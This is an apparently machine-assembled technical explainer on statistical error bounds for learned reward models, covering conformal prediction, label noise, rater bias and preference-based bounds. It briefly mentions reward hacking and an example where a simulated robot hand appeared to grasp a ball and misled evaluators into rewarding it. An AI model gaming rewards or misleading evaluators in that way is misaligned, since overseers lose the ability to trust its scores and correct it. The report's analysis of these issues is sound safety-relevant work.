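# Statistical error bounds for learned reward functions: choosing the tolerance, the failure rate and the confidence

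## What a bound on a learned reward claims

A learned reward function is a formula, usually a neural network, that developers fit to human judgments so that it can score an AI system's behaviour in people's place. Its scores differ from the ones people would give, and an error bound is a limit on the size of that difference. The bound comes with the share of cases that may exceed it and the confidence that the whole statement is true. Vouching for a learned reward requires all three numbers, and choosing one restricts the others.

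### Reward functions and where they come from

The setting is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a score for each and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher scores. The score is the reward. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. For a language model, the state can be a user's question and the action a whole answer. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule by which it chooses actions. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, give the standard objective, the expected discounted return:

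J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of a reward with each step into the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts about 35% as much as the same reward received now.

Designers sometimes write R by hand. Yu and colleagues mention a simulated walker whose reward combines survival, forward movement and a penalty for control effort. Nobody has such a formula for how helpful an answer is, and a poorly written one can lead to reward hacking, where the agent earns high scores through behaviour its designers did not want. Designers therefore turn to human feedback, of which three kinds matter here.

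When feedback comes as ratings, people score a piece of behaviour and a model learns to predict the score. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) treats the true reward of an episode as the average score it would receive on a scale of K levels.

With pairwise preferences, people see two answers to one prompt and pick the better. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of these choices, gives the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 as 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' rewards. If r₁ is higher than r₂ by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. Training then searches for the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Because the formula uses only the difference between the rewards, adding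 a constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt doesn't change any predicted preference, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. A reward fitted this way has no fixed zero, so its distance from a human score has no meaning until both are on a common scale.

When a person demonstrates a task, inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behavior is optimal. Many rewards meet this condition. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) notes that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Demonstrations also take time and effort, and a choice between two options gives little information, so *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses ratings instead.

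Human labels are imperfect evidence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that annotators work under time pressure, that reasonable ones disagree, and that some favor a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. The learned reward, R̂, must therefore be compared with the true reward, R, rather than with the labels. R is the score the human would give on full and careful judgment. Nobody observes R directly, so R̂ stands in for it. The error on one case is |R̂ − R|, with both rewards on a common scale. Every bound on this error assumes that a person's judgment fits on a single numerical scale.

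### The claim and its two probabilities

In full, the claim reads:

> With confidence 1 − δ, at most a share α of the cases drawn from distribution D have an error above ε.

In symbols, with x for a case:

Pr over calibration sets [ Pr over x from D ( |R̂(x) − R(x)| > ε ) ≤ α ] ≥ 1 − δ

The distribution D is the process that produces the cases, such as this month's user questions with the current model's answers. If the questions or the model change, the claim no longer covers what the system does. The error bound ε is the largest tolerated error, and the failure rate α is the largest share of cases whose error may exceed ε. Because α is a share of all cases drawn from D, the claim can be true even if every failure falls on one kind of question.

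The same claim can be stated in terms of intervals, which links it to a large statistical literature. The error is at most ε exactly when the true reward lies in the interval from R̂ − ε to R̂ + ε. Statisticians call the share of cases in which such an interval contains the true value its coverage, so a failure rate of at most α means coverage of at least 1 − α.

The evidence comes from a calibration set of n human-labelled cases that were not used to fit R̂. These cases are kept separate because a flexible function usually errs less on the cases it was fitted to than on new ones. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) splits the data in the same way. One part trains the predictor by any method, and the other is used to establish a guarantee that holds however well or badly the predictor was trained.

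The calibration cases must also be exchangeable with the future ones. Cases are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes, so a new case is statistically indistinguishable from those in the calibration set. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card dealt changes the odds for the next. Calibration questions collected in January are not exchangeable with new questions in July if users have begun to ask about different things. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), which calibrates reward models that score individual reasoning steps, relies on an exchangeable validation set for its guarantee.

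The bound involves two probabilities, one nested inside the other. The inner one, α, is for the chance that R̂ misjudges the answer to a new question by more than ε. The outer one, δ, is for the chance that the calibration set is misleading. If that set happens to contain too few hard questions, the measured errors are too small, so the ε computed from them is too small and the real failure rate exceeds α for as long as the bound is used. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) describes this in terms of coverage, which varies from one calibration draw to another but is fixed once calibration is over. The claim that the failure rate is at most α is then either true or false, and the confidence 1 − δ describes how often the procedure produces a true claim.

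Conformal prediction, the most common method, ranks the errors on a calibration set and takes one near the top as its bound. This guarantees a coverage of at least 1 − α on average over calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, work out the spread around that average. With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, and by their formula almost half of all calibration sets lead to a coverage below 90%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) also separates the mean coverage, which the standard guarantee controls, from the lower tail, which determines how often a bad calibration occurs. Reducing δ from almost one half to 5% requires a somewhat larger ε.

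"The error is below 0.1 with high probability" can mean three things. It can mean that most cases have an error below 0.1, that the analyst is confident of some statement about the cases, or that the probability is taken over the calibration set and the new case together, as in the average guarantee. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, separated these readings with a two-parameter definition. The average guarantee in that paper needs only exchangeable cases, while the two-parameter result assumes independent draws.

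Inconsistent notation adds to the confusion. Vovk writes ε for the share of failures, which this report calls α. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) uses ε for a limit on the average loss and α for the chance that the limit fails, which this report calls δ. Brown and colleagues use ε for the amount of value that an agent's policy gives up. The safest habit is to check which random draw each probability refers to. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), a paper on training language models from preference pairs, specifies the draw. It limits the share of preference outcomes that its prediction sets miss, and the limit holds with a stated probability over the draw of the calibration sample.

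Bates and colleagues trace this two-layer form to the tolerance regions of the 1940s, which contain, for example, 90% of future points with probability 99%. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) brought it into computer science and is the origin of what is now called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. *A theory of the learnable* (2018), a blog summary of that paper, restates the definition, which uses a single number h for both layers: with probability at least 1 − 1/h, the learner finds a program whose mistakes have a total weight of at most 1/h under D. "Probably" refers to the outer layer and "approximately" to the inner one. Valiant's programs are either right or wrong on each case, but an error in a reward has a size, so a claim about it needs an extra number, ε, to define what counts as a failure.

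Later work uses the same name for a different measure. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys guarantees that a policy's value is within ε of the best achievable value with probability 1 − δ. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) defines "probably approximately aligned" policies in the same way, with social welfare as the value. In both papers, "approximately" refers to lost value, and neither guarantee includes an α.

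### Average, quantile and largest error

A bound on a share of cases is one of several things that a set of errors might support. An invented data set makes the alternatives concrete. Suppose that true and learned rewards both run from 0 to 1, and that a calibration set of 1,000 answers yields these errors, sorted by size:

- the 900 smallest rise from 0.0001 to 0.0900 in steps of 0.0001;
- the next 90 rise from 0.091 to 0.180 in steps of 0.001;
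- the last ten rise from 0.26 to 0.98 in steps of 0.08.

The empirical distribution of these 1,000 errors gives the share that are at or below any given value. Here, 90% are at or below 0.09 and 99% are at or below 0.18. A quantile does the inverse and gives the value for a chosen share. The 90% quantile is the smallest value with at least 90% of the errors at or below it, which here is 0.09.

The table compares this "mixed" set with two other invented sets that have the same average. In the "even" set, every error is 0.059. In the "extreme" set, 942 errors are 0.001 and 58 are 1, the largest error the scale allows.

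| | Mixed | Even | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| 90% quantile | 0.090 | 0.059 | 0.001 |
| 99% quantile | 0.180 | 0.059 | 1 |
| Largest | 0.98 | 0.059 | 1 |

An average error of 0.059 is reassuring in the even set, but the extreme set has the same average with 58 answers on which the learned reward is as wrong as it can be, such as full marks for a worthless answer. The average limits the share of large errors only loosely. Since errors cannot be negative, at most 0.059/0.5, or about 12%, can reach 0.5. In the mixed set the actual share is 0.7%. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) develops bounds on quantiles for this reason, arguing that the expected loss is not enough where the distribution of errors matters.

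A quantile can also hide failures, as the extreme set shows. This set has by far the best 90% quantile of the three, because all its failures fall within the worst 10% of cases, which that quantile leaves out. Lowering α to 1% reveals them. Even then, the quantile does not show how bad the remaining cases are. In the mixed set, the ten errors above 0.18 could all be 0.19, or all be 1, and the quantile would be the same. The average of the worst 1%, known as conditional value at risk, is 0.62 in that set. Snell and colleagues express these measures as a weighted average of all the quantiles. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and weight on the upper end alone gives the average of the worst cases. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) uses the same family of measures.

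A bound on the largest error would be the strongest claim of the three, but sampling alone cannot establish one below the trivial limit set by the scale. The largest of 1,000 measured errors need not be the largest in D. If one case in 10,000 has an error of 1, a calibration set of 1,000 misses every such case with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 90%. Claims about every case therefore require a further assumption. *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) assumes that each observed reward comes with a margin U and that the true reward is never more than U below the observed one. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* bounds the gap between estimated and true reward on any trajectory, but assumes that human scores follow a known formula with unknown weights. If such an assumption is doubtful, the bound is equally doubtful. The quantile claim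 requires only that the cases are drawn in the right way and that the labels are good enough to measure the error.

### What a larger ε gives away

Raising ε always makes the claim easier to support, because fewer errors exceed a larger ε. In the mixed set, 500 of the 1,000 errors exceed 0.05, 100 exceed 0.09, 80 exceed 0.11 and ten exceed 0.18. With α = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the data cannot support the claim at ε = 0.05, because half the errors exceed it. At 0.09 the observed share is exactly 10%, which leaves no margin for the chance that the calibration set contains unusually few large errors. At 0.11 the share is 8%, which is low enough to support the claim.

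The same logic applies to tolerances above 0.11. If ε is 1, the whole range of the reward, the claim holds with α and δ both zero and no calibration set, because the interval from R̂ − 1 to R̂ + 1 covers every score a human could give. This is true of any R̂, including one that outputs random numbers on the scale. Methods in this field deliberately allow this trivial case. Bates and colleagues assume that the largest prediction set available has no risk, so that their procedure always has something valid to return. The drawback, Angelopoulos and Bates warn, is that a guarantee can hold for a worthless model and yield sets too large to be useful.

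For a reward between 0 and 1, the claim is already empty at ε = 0.5, because a function that returns 0.5 for every answer never has an error above 0.5. The same limit applies to comparisons. If two answers both have errors of at most ε, their learned scores are guaranteed to rank them correctly only when the scores differ by more than 2ε. At ε = 0.11 the gap must exceed 0.22, and the scores of a good answer and a bad one may well differ by that much. At ε = 0.5 the gap must exceed 1, which is impossible on this scale.

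## Measuring the error when the true reward cannot be observed

Section 1 treated the 1,000 errors of the mixed set as distances from the true reward R, which nobody observes. A real calibration set contains labels, which are either raters' scores or their choices between two answers. The analyst measures how far R̂ is from these labels and has to infer from that how far it is from R. With scores, this inference requires a larger ε or a larger α. Choices support much weaker conclusions, and the construction in *LatentCP-DPO* gives no upper limit on the error from them.

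### Putting both functions on one scale

An agent's best policy stays the same if a constant is added to every reward or every reward is multiplied by a positive number. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) states this for tasks that never end and have a discount factor below 1. (If the agent can end the task early, a constant bonus per step does change its behaviour, because it rewards the agent for continuing.) Neither change makes a learned reward wrong, but both change its measured error.

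Suppose the true rewards of three answers are 0, 0.6 and 1, and the learned reward is 3 + 10R, which gives 3, 9 and 13. The raw errors are 3, 8.4 and 12, although the learned reward ranks the answers correctly and spaces them in the right proportions. Rescaling each function by its own smallest and largest values removes the discrepancy:

R′ = (R − min R) / (max R − min R)

The learned scores become 0, 0.6 and 1, and every error is zero.

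The raw distance between two rewards can also be small when they rank policies in opposite ways. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, note that this happens if one is a reward multiplied by a tiny positive number and the other is the same reward multiplied by the negative of that number. Suppose two answers have true rewards of 0.01 and 0 and learned rewards of 0 and 0.01. Neither error exceeds 0.01, but the ranking is backwards. Rescaling both rewards to run from 0 to 1 raises each error to 1.

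The formula is fragile because it depends on extreme values. If R̂ equals R on every answer except one worthless answer, to which it gives 10, dividing by the new maximum turns a correct 0.8 into 0.08. A single failure then shows up as a large error on almost every good answer. An extreme value shared by both functions hides errors instead. If both give one catastrophic answer −99 and all the others scores between 0 and 1, rescaling puts the others between 0.99 and 1, so a learned reward that shuffles them has errors of at most 0.01.

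Fixing the scale in advance is safer. The ends of the rating form can serve as 0 and 1 for R. The analyst can fit the conversion for R̂ on cases outside the calibration set and clip the results to the range 0 to 1. The conversion is then part of R̂, so the bound covers an agent only if the agent is trained on the converted function.

Some harmless differences remain after any such rescaling. Gleave and colleagues also treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ by a term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any bounded function of the state and s′ is the state that follows s. For example, a robot might earn a little for each step towards a door and lose it for each step away. Over a long path the terms cancel, except for one that depends only on the starting state. For a language model that answers once, the term is a constant for each prompt. If R̂ is 0.3 too high for every answer to one question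 and 0.3 too low for every answer to another, the best answer to each question is the same under R̂ as under R, even though every absolute error is 0.3.

Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC, removes these terms before correlating two reward functions. The STARC distances also remove harmless differences that average to zero over the possible next states, and then standardise the scale. Both give a single number for a pair of functions, so neither has a failure rate α. They are still useful for checking whether a large ε reflects real disagreement. Brown and colleagues point out that many rewards share an optimal policy, so a difference between R̂ and R doesn't by itself show misalignment.

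### Scores from raters

Let y be the label of a case, on the same scale as R. If the label is never more than b away from R, then

|R̂ − R| ≤ |R̂ − y| + |y − R| ≤ measured error + b

and the bound on the true error is the bound on the measured error plus b. Section 1 found that the invented mixed set can support ε = 0.11 with α = 0.1 and 95% confidence. If those 1,000 errors are distances from labels and b is 0.05, the supported claim has ε = 0.16, with α and δ unchanged. Two answers then need learned scores more than 0.32 apart, up from 0.22, before their ranking is safe.

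Gleave and colleagues suggest using the same step when the true reward is expensive to query. They propose querying it a limited number of times and fitting a stand-in within a known distance b of it. Any number of learned rewards can then be compared with the stand-in, adding b to each result. This means ε cannot be below b, even for a perfect R̂.

A limit that holds for every label is rarely believable. A weaker assumption is that all but a share β of the labels lie within b of R. The error can then exceed ε + b only if the measured error exceeds ε or the label is more than b from R, so the failure rate is at most α + β.

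Averaging the ratings of several raters reduces b if their mistakes are independent. If single ratings scatter around R with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of m ratings has a standard deviation of 0.2/√m. With 16 raters per case this is 0.05, and if the scatter is roughly normal, about 95% of the averages lie within 0.1 of R. The mixed set then supports ε = 0.21 with a failure rate of 15%. With 64 raters, about 95% of the averages lie within 0.05 of R, and ε falls to 0.16. Without the assumptions about the shape and spread of the scatter, many more raters are needed. Hoeffding's inequality assumes only independent ratings between 0 and 1, but it requires 185 raters to guarantee that the average is within 0.1 of its expected value with 95% probability.

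When the label noise is independent, adding b is often overcautious, because the noise has already inflated the measured errors. Suppose R̂ − R is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the labels add independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The 90% quantile of the true errors is 0.08, and that of the measured errors is 0.18. A bound of 0.18 is therefore valid without adding b, and is already more than twice as large as it needs to be.

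Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, prove that noisy labels are safe in this sense under several conditions, such as when the noise is symmetric and the distribution of true labels is symmetric with a single peak. They also tested this on photographs, each scored for beauty from 1 to 10 by about 200 people. They treated the average of all a photograph's scores as its true label and the average of ten randomly chosen scores as its noisy label. They trained a model on 34,000 noisy labels, calibrated its intervals on 7,778 more, and tested them on 7,778 true labels. The intervals were wider than those calibrated on true labels and contained the true label more often than the promised 90%. In a similar test on image classification, using one annotator's label instead of the majority vote of about 50 raised coverage from 90% to about 93%.

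An analyst who knows the noise level can recover some of the lost precision. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) corrects the calibration for noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 and gets intervals close to those from clean labels. Assuming too much noise makes the intervals too narrow, so they miss the true value more often than they should. Assuming too little only leaves them too wide, so a low estimate of the noise is safer.

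Still, calibrating on noisy labels is not always safe. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024), which predicts how annotators' labels will be distributed, states that such calibration guarantees coverage of the noisy labels only. One may expect the guarantee to extend to the truth, because noise tends to enlarge the sets, but a proof needs assumptions about the noise. These are needed because, as Einbinder and colleagues show, any noise that changes the labels lowers coverage of the truth under some way of scoring errors.

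### Errors that raters share

In the photograph experiment, the average of 200 people was the truth by definition. The experiment could therefore measure what happens to independent noise, but it could not detect a mistake that all 200 people made.

Suppose raters score every confident-sounding answer 0.2 too high. Adding more raters doesn't help, because their average score for these answers settles at R + 0.2. R̂ also learns from the same kind of rater. If it learns their bias perfectly, it too scores these answers 0.2 too high, so the measured error on them is zero while the true error is 0.2. Unlike the noise in the previous examples, which widened the bound, this bias cancels out of the measurement. The same can happen when a learned model supplies the labels, since its errors may not be independent of R̂'s.

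Einbinder and colleagues' simulations fit this account. They trained a model on 8,000 cases with noisy labels, calibrated it on 2,000 more and tested it on 5,000 with clean labels. When the noise averaged zero, the intervals contained the true label more often than intended, even if the noise was lopsided. Coverage fell below the target when the noise only pushed labels upwards, or when it pulled each label part of the way to the mean, as raters do when they avoid the ends of a scale. When they trained the model on clean labels and kept the upward bias only in the calibration labels, coverage no longer fell short. The model had not learned the bias, so the bias added to the measured error and widened the intervals.

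Raters can share a mistake because they all see the same incomplete information. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which an AI had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The evaluators watched a video and sometimes believed that the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Raters can also share a mistake because they lack competence. They may read a whole mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

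Lang and Forré put this into a formula. A stretch of behaviour has features, such as "the ball is in the hand", each present to some degree, and the human attaches a value to each feature. The true return is the sum of the values, weighted by the degrees to which the features are present. The human's feedback is the same sum with the degrees that the human believes in. The label is therefore wrong by

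Σ (believed degree − actual degree) × value, summed over the features.

If holding the ball is worth the whole scale from 0 to 1, a believed degree of 1 and an actual degree of 0 make the label off by 1. Any b large enough to cover that error would be too large to be useful, so the analyst has to count the case in β.

They propose treating the feedback as a judgement of the behaviour the rater believed had occurred. Praise for the misplaced hand is good evidence that people value grasping, if we know the rater thought the hand was grasping. This requires a model of what raters believe after each observation. Even with a correct model, several sets of values can fit the feedback. The ambiguity disappears if linear combinations of the rater's beliefs about the available observations cover every combination of features that can occur. Since nobody has an exact list of the features people think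 in, Lang and Forré suggest using more general models that include the true one as a special case, perhaps built from large pretrained networks. The work is theoretical and doesn't give a value of b for any real group of raters.

A developer can use an audit to estimate the error in the ordinary labels. The developer gives some raters a second camera angle, or more time and better tools, and compares their scores with the ordinary labels on the same cases. The analyst can then estimate a tolerance b and a failure rate β from the differences. These estimates are only as good as the careful scores, which are still human judgments.

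### What a choice between two answers reveals

A preference label records only which answer won, so we cannot compute its distance from R̂. To infer rewards from these labels, an analyst needs a model of how people choose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, introduced in section 1, the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers answer 1 is the reward difference r₁ − r₂. If 80% of people prefer answer 1, the odds are 4 to 1 and the difference is ln 4, about 1.39. At 90%, the difference is ln 9, about 2.20.

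Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to choices fixes the reward's scale in a way that ratings don't. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy, but it changes the predicted choices, so only one scale fits the data. Differences on that scale measure how consistently raters agree. If everybody prefers the version of an essay without a spelling mistake, the difference is enormous, although the raters may hardly care about the mistake. A bound in these units limits R̂'s error about the odds of a choice, and converting it to a bound on a 0-to-1 score requires a further assumption about how the two scales relate.

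Large differences are also hard to estimate. If eight of ten raters prefer answer 1, the estimated difference is ln 4. If all ten do, the odds are 10 to 0 and the estimate is infinite. A true difference of 4 would usually produce ten votes out of ten, and so would a difference of 40.

### From predicted choices to reward differences

In *Beyond Prediction*, Zheng, Zhou and Zhu (2026) developed LatentCP, a method for hidden quantities of this kind. It requires past cases with visible responses and a known rule that gives the probability of each response for every possible hidden value. It doesn't require observing any hidden values or knowing their distribution. *LatentCP-DPO*, a later paper by other researchers, applies the method to preferences, with the reward difference as the hidden value and Bradley–Terry as the rule.

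The method first predicts something observable, the outcome of a new comparison. It fits a preliminary model to one part of the labelled comparisons and uses another part to calibrate a conformal set, which contains that outcome with probability at least 1 − κ (both papers write γ for κ). With two answers, the set can contain "answer 1 wins", "answer 2 wins", both or neither.

The second step inverts the set of outcomes to get a set of reward differences. For each candidate difference, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that the outcome falls inside the set, and the method keeps the candidate if this probability is at least 1 − κ/α. The kept candidates contain the true difference with probability at least 1 − α. To prove this, consider the probability of an outcome outside the set at the true difference. It is at most κ on average, by the conformal guarantee. Since it is nonnegative,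 Markov's inequality implies that it exceeds κ/α, which would exclude the true difference, with probability at most α. The probability 1 − α is taken over the calibration set and the new comparison together, so this is an average guarantee in the sense of section 1, without a separate δ.

Take α = 0.10 and κ = 0.02. The ratio κ/α is 0.2, so a candidate survives if it gives the predicted outcomes a probability of at least 80%. If the conformal set contains only "answer 1 wins", the surviving differences are those of at least

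ln((α − κ)/κ) = ln(0.08/0.02) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

and there is no upper limit, because a difference of 5 or 500 makes a win for answer 1 even more probable. If the set contains both outcomes, every difference survives. If it is empty, *LatentCP-DPO* keeps every difference as a precaution. No case gives a finite interval around R̂'s difference, and so none gives a finite two-sided ε.

A one-sided limit can still show that R̂ is wrong. If R̂ puts the two answers 0.5 apart and the smallest true difference not ruled out is 1.39, R̂ understates the gap by at least 0.89. But if R̂ puts them 2 apart, it might be exactly right or wrong by any amount. If an analyst assumed that no true difference exceeds 3, which corresponds to 95% agreement, a one-outcome set would leave the range from 1.39 to 3, or 2.19 ± 0.81. The upper end of that range comes from the assumption, not the data.

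With repeated votes, the data would supply an upper end for the range. Zheng and colleagues' inversion works for any response with a known rule, so the response can be the number of votes for answer 1 among ten independent raters. If the conformal set is "five to nine votes", the differences that give this set a probability of at least 80% range from about 0.34 to 1.74. The range is finite because a much larger difference would usually produce ten votes, which the set excludes. This approach requires ten labels per comparison, and the range is infinite again if the conformal set includes ten votes.

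Even the one-sided limit is often unavailable, because people's choices are hard to predict. *LatentCP-DPO* includes a test on HelpSteer2, a collection of human preferences between pairs of answers. At a target coverage of 90%, the trained model's outcome sets contained an average of 1.66 of the two outcomes, so at least about two thirds of the sets contained both. A κ of 0.02 requires 98% coverage, which makes the sets even larger. In another test, with six answers per prompt and α = 0.30, all the rankings in the set agreed on the order of at least one pair of answers for 0.15% of prompts at κ = 0.01 and 28% at κ = 0.28.

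All of this assumes that choices follow Bradley–Terry with the true rewards. The coverage theorem in *LatentCP-DPO* also says what happens if they don't. Let m be the average distance between the real choice probabilities and those that the true rewards imply. For two answers this is the absolute difference between two percentages. The chance of missing the true difference is then at most

α × (1 + m/κ)

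or 1, if that is smaller. With α = 0.10, κ = 0.02 and m = 0.02, the limit doubles to 0.20. At m = 0.18 it reaches 1 and promises nothing. A larger κ makes the claim less sensitive to m, but it weakens what a one-outcome set can say:

| κ, with α = 0.10 | Smallest difference left by a one-outcome set | Failure bound at m = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 | 1.39 | 0.20 |
| 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
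| 0.05 | 0 | 0.14 |

For a single pair, some reward difference matches any choice probability strictly between 0% and 100%, so a mismatch means that people's choices do not reflect R. Biases that raters share enter the theorem through this mismatch, m. Suppose that in one comparison out of ten, a misleading video makes 90% of raters prefer an answer that only 10% would prefer based on the true rewards. Then m is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and at κ = 0.02 the failure bound rises from 0.10 to 0.50. This m cannot be determined from the recorded choices, so its value must also come from an audit.

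When the choice model holds, the guarantee is very conservative. In simulations where Zheng and colleagues knew the hidden values, LatentCP reached its 90% target in every setting. Methods that first guessed one hidden value per response, or estimated the distribution of hidden values, often fell short. In one setting, a value and its negative produced identical responses, and LatentCP correctly kept both. Its sets were larger than those of a method that could see the hidden values, as expected. *LatentCP-DPO* assigned known rewards to six answers for each of several thousand real prompts and simulated people's rankings. With α = 0.30, the theorem guarantees 70% coverage of the true rewards, and the sets achieved 97.5%. Coverage stayed at about 98% when the simulation swapped two neighbouring answers in 10% of rankings, or made choices up to 10% more erratic. These disturbances are random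 and favour no kind of answer, so the result doesn't show how shared bias would affect coverage.

*LatentCP-DPO* uses the sets for training rather than for certifying a reward. It optimises the policy for the least favourable reward differences in each set, which discourages overconfidence. On HelpSteer2, the trained model agreed with 59.7% of held-out human choices, against 58.4% for standard training on the same preferences. When the researchers flipped 20% of the training labels, standard training fell from 57.1% to 54.1% between the fourth and eighth pass over the data, while the new method stayed near 57.4%. With six answers per prompt, the two methods were nearly equal, at 66.6% and 66.5%.

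The paper proves that this caution can leave a shortfall that more data doesn't remove. With α = 0.10 and κ = 0.02, if a set contains only "answer 1 wins", the method targets an 80% preference for answer 1, which is a difference of 1.39, whether the true difference is 1.5 or 3. The proof uses a case with one prompt and two answers. The learned difference can only be 1.39, 0 or −1.39 (or a value closer to 0, if the model class doesn't reach that far), and the true difference lies a fixed distance from all of them. The policy therefore falls short of the best one by a fixed amount, however many labelled comparisons or unlabelled prompts the developer adds. This shortfall can be small. In a simulation with 48 prompts, it fell from 0.00057 with 128 unlabelled prompt draws to 0.000027 with about a million, and levelled off just above the 0.0000266 that the method would reach with unlimited draws.

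## Computing the error bound from held-out errors

When raters have scored a set of held-out cases, the analyst sorts the measured errors on those cases from smallest to largest and takes one of them as the error bound. The three rules below use different positions in this list because each gives a different guarantee about future cases.

### The procedure

1. Before training, set aside n cases drawn at random from the distribution D that the claim will cover.
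2. Train R̂ on other data and freeze it, together with its conversion to the common scale.
3. Collect human scores for the n cases and compute the error |R̂ − y| on each.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
5. Compute a rank k from n, α and, where the rule uses it, δ. Report the k-th smallest error as ε.

The rank doesn't depend on the errors, so the analyst can fix it before seeing any of them. If the labels may be off by up to b, section 2's correction adds b to the result.

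Freezing R̂ also rules out using the calibration set to choose between versions of it. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) includes an exercise on this mistake, in which a developer calibrates two models on the same cases and keeps the one with the lower error. That model's error may be lower partly by chance, so its errors on those cases can be smaller than its errors on new ones, and the guarantee no longer holds. Training an agent against R̂ afterwards causes a different problem, since it changes the cases that R̂ scores (section 7).

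The mixed set in section 1 had an extreme tail by design. A second invented set, also with 1,000 errors on a scale from 0 to 1, serves as the example from here on. These are some of its sorted errors:

| Rank | 916 | 951 | 962 | 989 | 990 | 996 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

With α = δ = 0.05, the three rules give ranks 951, 962 and 989, and therefore error bounds of 0.11, 0.12 and 0.19.

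### Split conformal: the next case, on average

The split conformal rule multiplies n + 1 by 1 − α and rounds up:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

To see why, suppose that no two errors are equal, and rank the n calibration errors and the error on one future case together from smallest to largest. If all n + 1 cases are exchangeable, the future error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration error exactly when its rank is at most k, which has probability k/(n + 1). This probability is at least 1 − α when k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Ties can only raise it.

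For n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the product is 950.95, so k is 951 and ε is 0.11. The probability of covering the next case is 951/1,001, or 95.005%. Rank 950, the ordinary 95% quantile, would give only 94.9%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* also presents the correction as a stricter limit on the share of failures in the calibration set, α − (1 − α)/n, which here is 4.905% instead of 5%. This is equivalent to counting the future case as a failure in advance, since 49 calibration failures plus one make 50 out of 1,001, just under 5%.

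The 95.005% is an average over calibration sets. If the cases are independent draws from D, we can also work out how the coverage varies around it. Let F(t) be the share of all cases in D whose error is at most t. For a continuous distribution, replacing each error by its value of F turns the n errors into n independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The coverage achieved by the k-th smallest error is then the k-th smallest of n uniform draws. This has a known distribution:

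coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

The result does not depend on the shape of the error distribution, so it is the same however accurate R̂ is. If errors can be tied, the coverage is at least as high as the Beta distribution implies.

In the example, the distribution is Beta(951, 50). Its standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points, and about 48% of calibration sets lead to a failure rate above 5%. Most of these exceed it only slightly. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, calculated the failure rate that the conformal rank does guarantee with 95% confidence. For a nominal 5%, it is:

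| Calibration cases | Failure rate guaranteed with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 8.92% |
| 1,000 | 6.18% |
| 10,000 | 5.36% |
| 100,000 | 5.11% |

Coverage varies much more between calibration sets when the sets are small. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* gives an example with 30 calibration cases and a target coverage of 90%, where the rule chooses the 28th smallest error. About 15% of calibration sets give coverage below 85%, and about 4% give coverage below 80%.

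### The tolerance bound: adding a confidence level

A developer usually has one calibration set and wants some assurance about that one. The tolerance rule chooses the smallest k for which

Pr[ Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k ] ≤ δ

where Binomial(n, 1 − α) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability 1 − α.

The proof again uses the uniform draws. A calibration set is misleading if its k-th smallest error covers less than 1 − α of the cases in D. The k-th smallest uniform draw is then below 1 − α, which happens exactly when at least k of the n draws are below 1 − α. Each draw is below 1 − α with probability 1 − α, independently of the others, so the number of such draws is binomial. The formula keeps the probability of a misleading set at or below δ.

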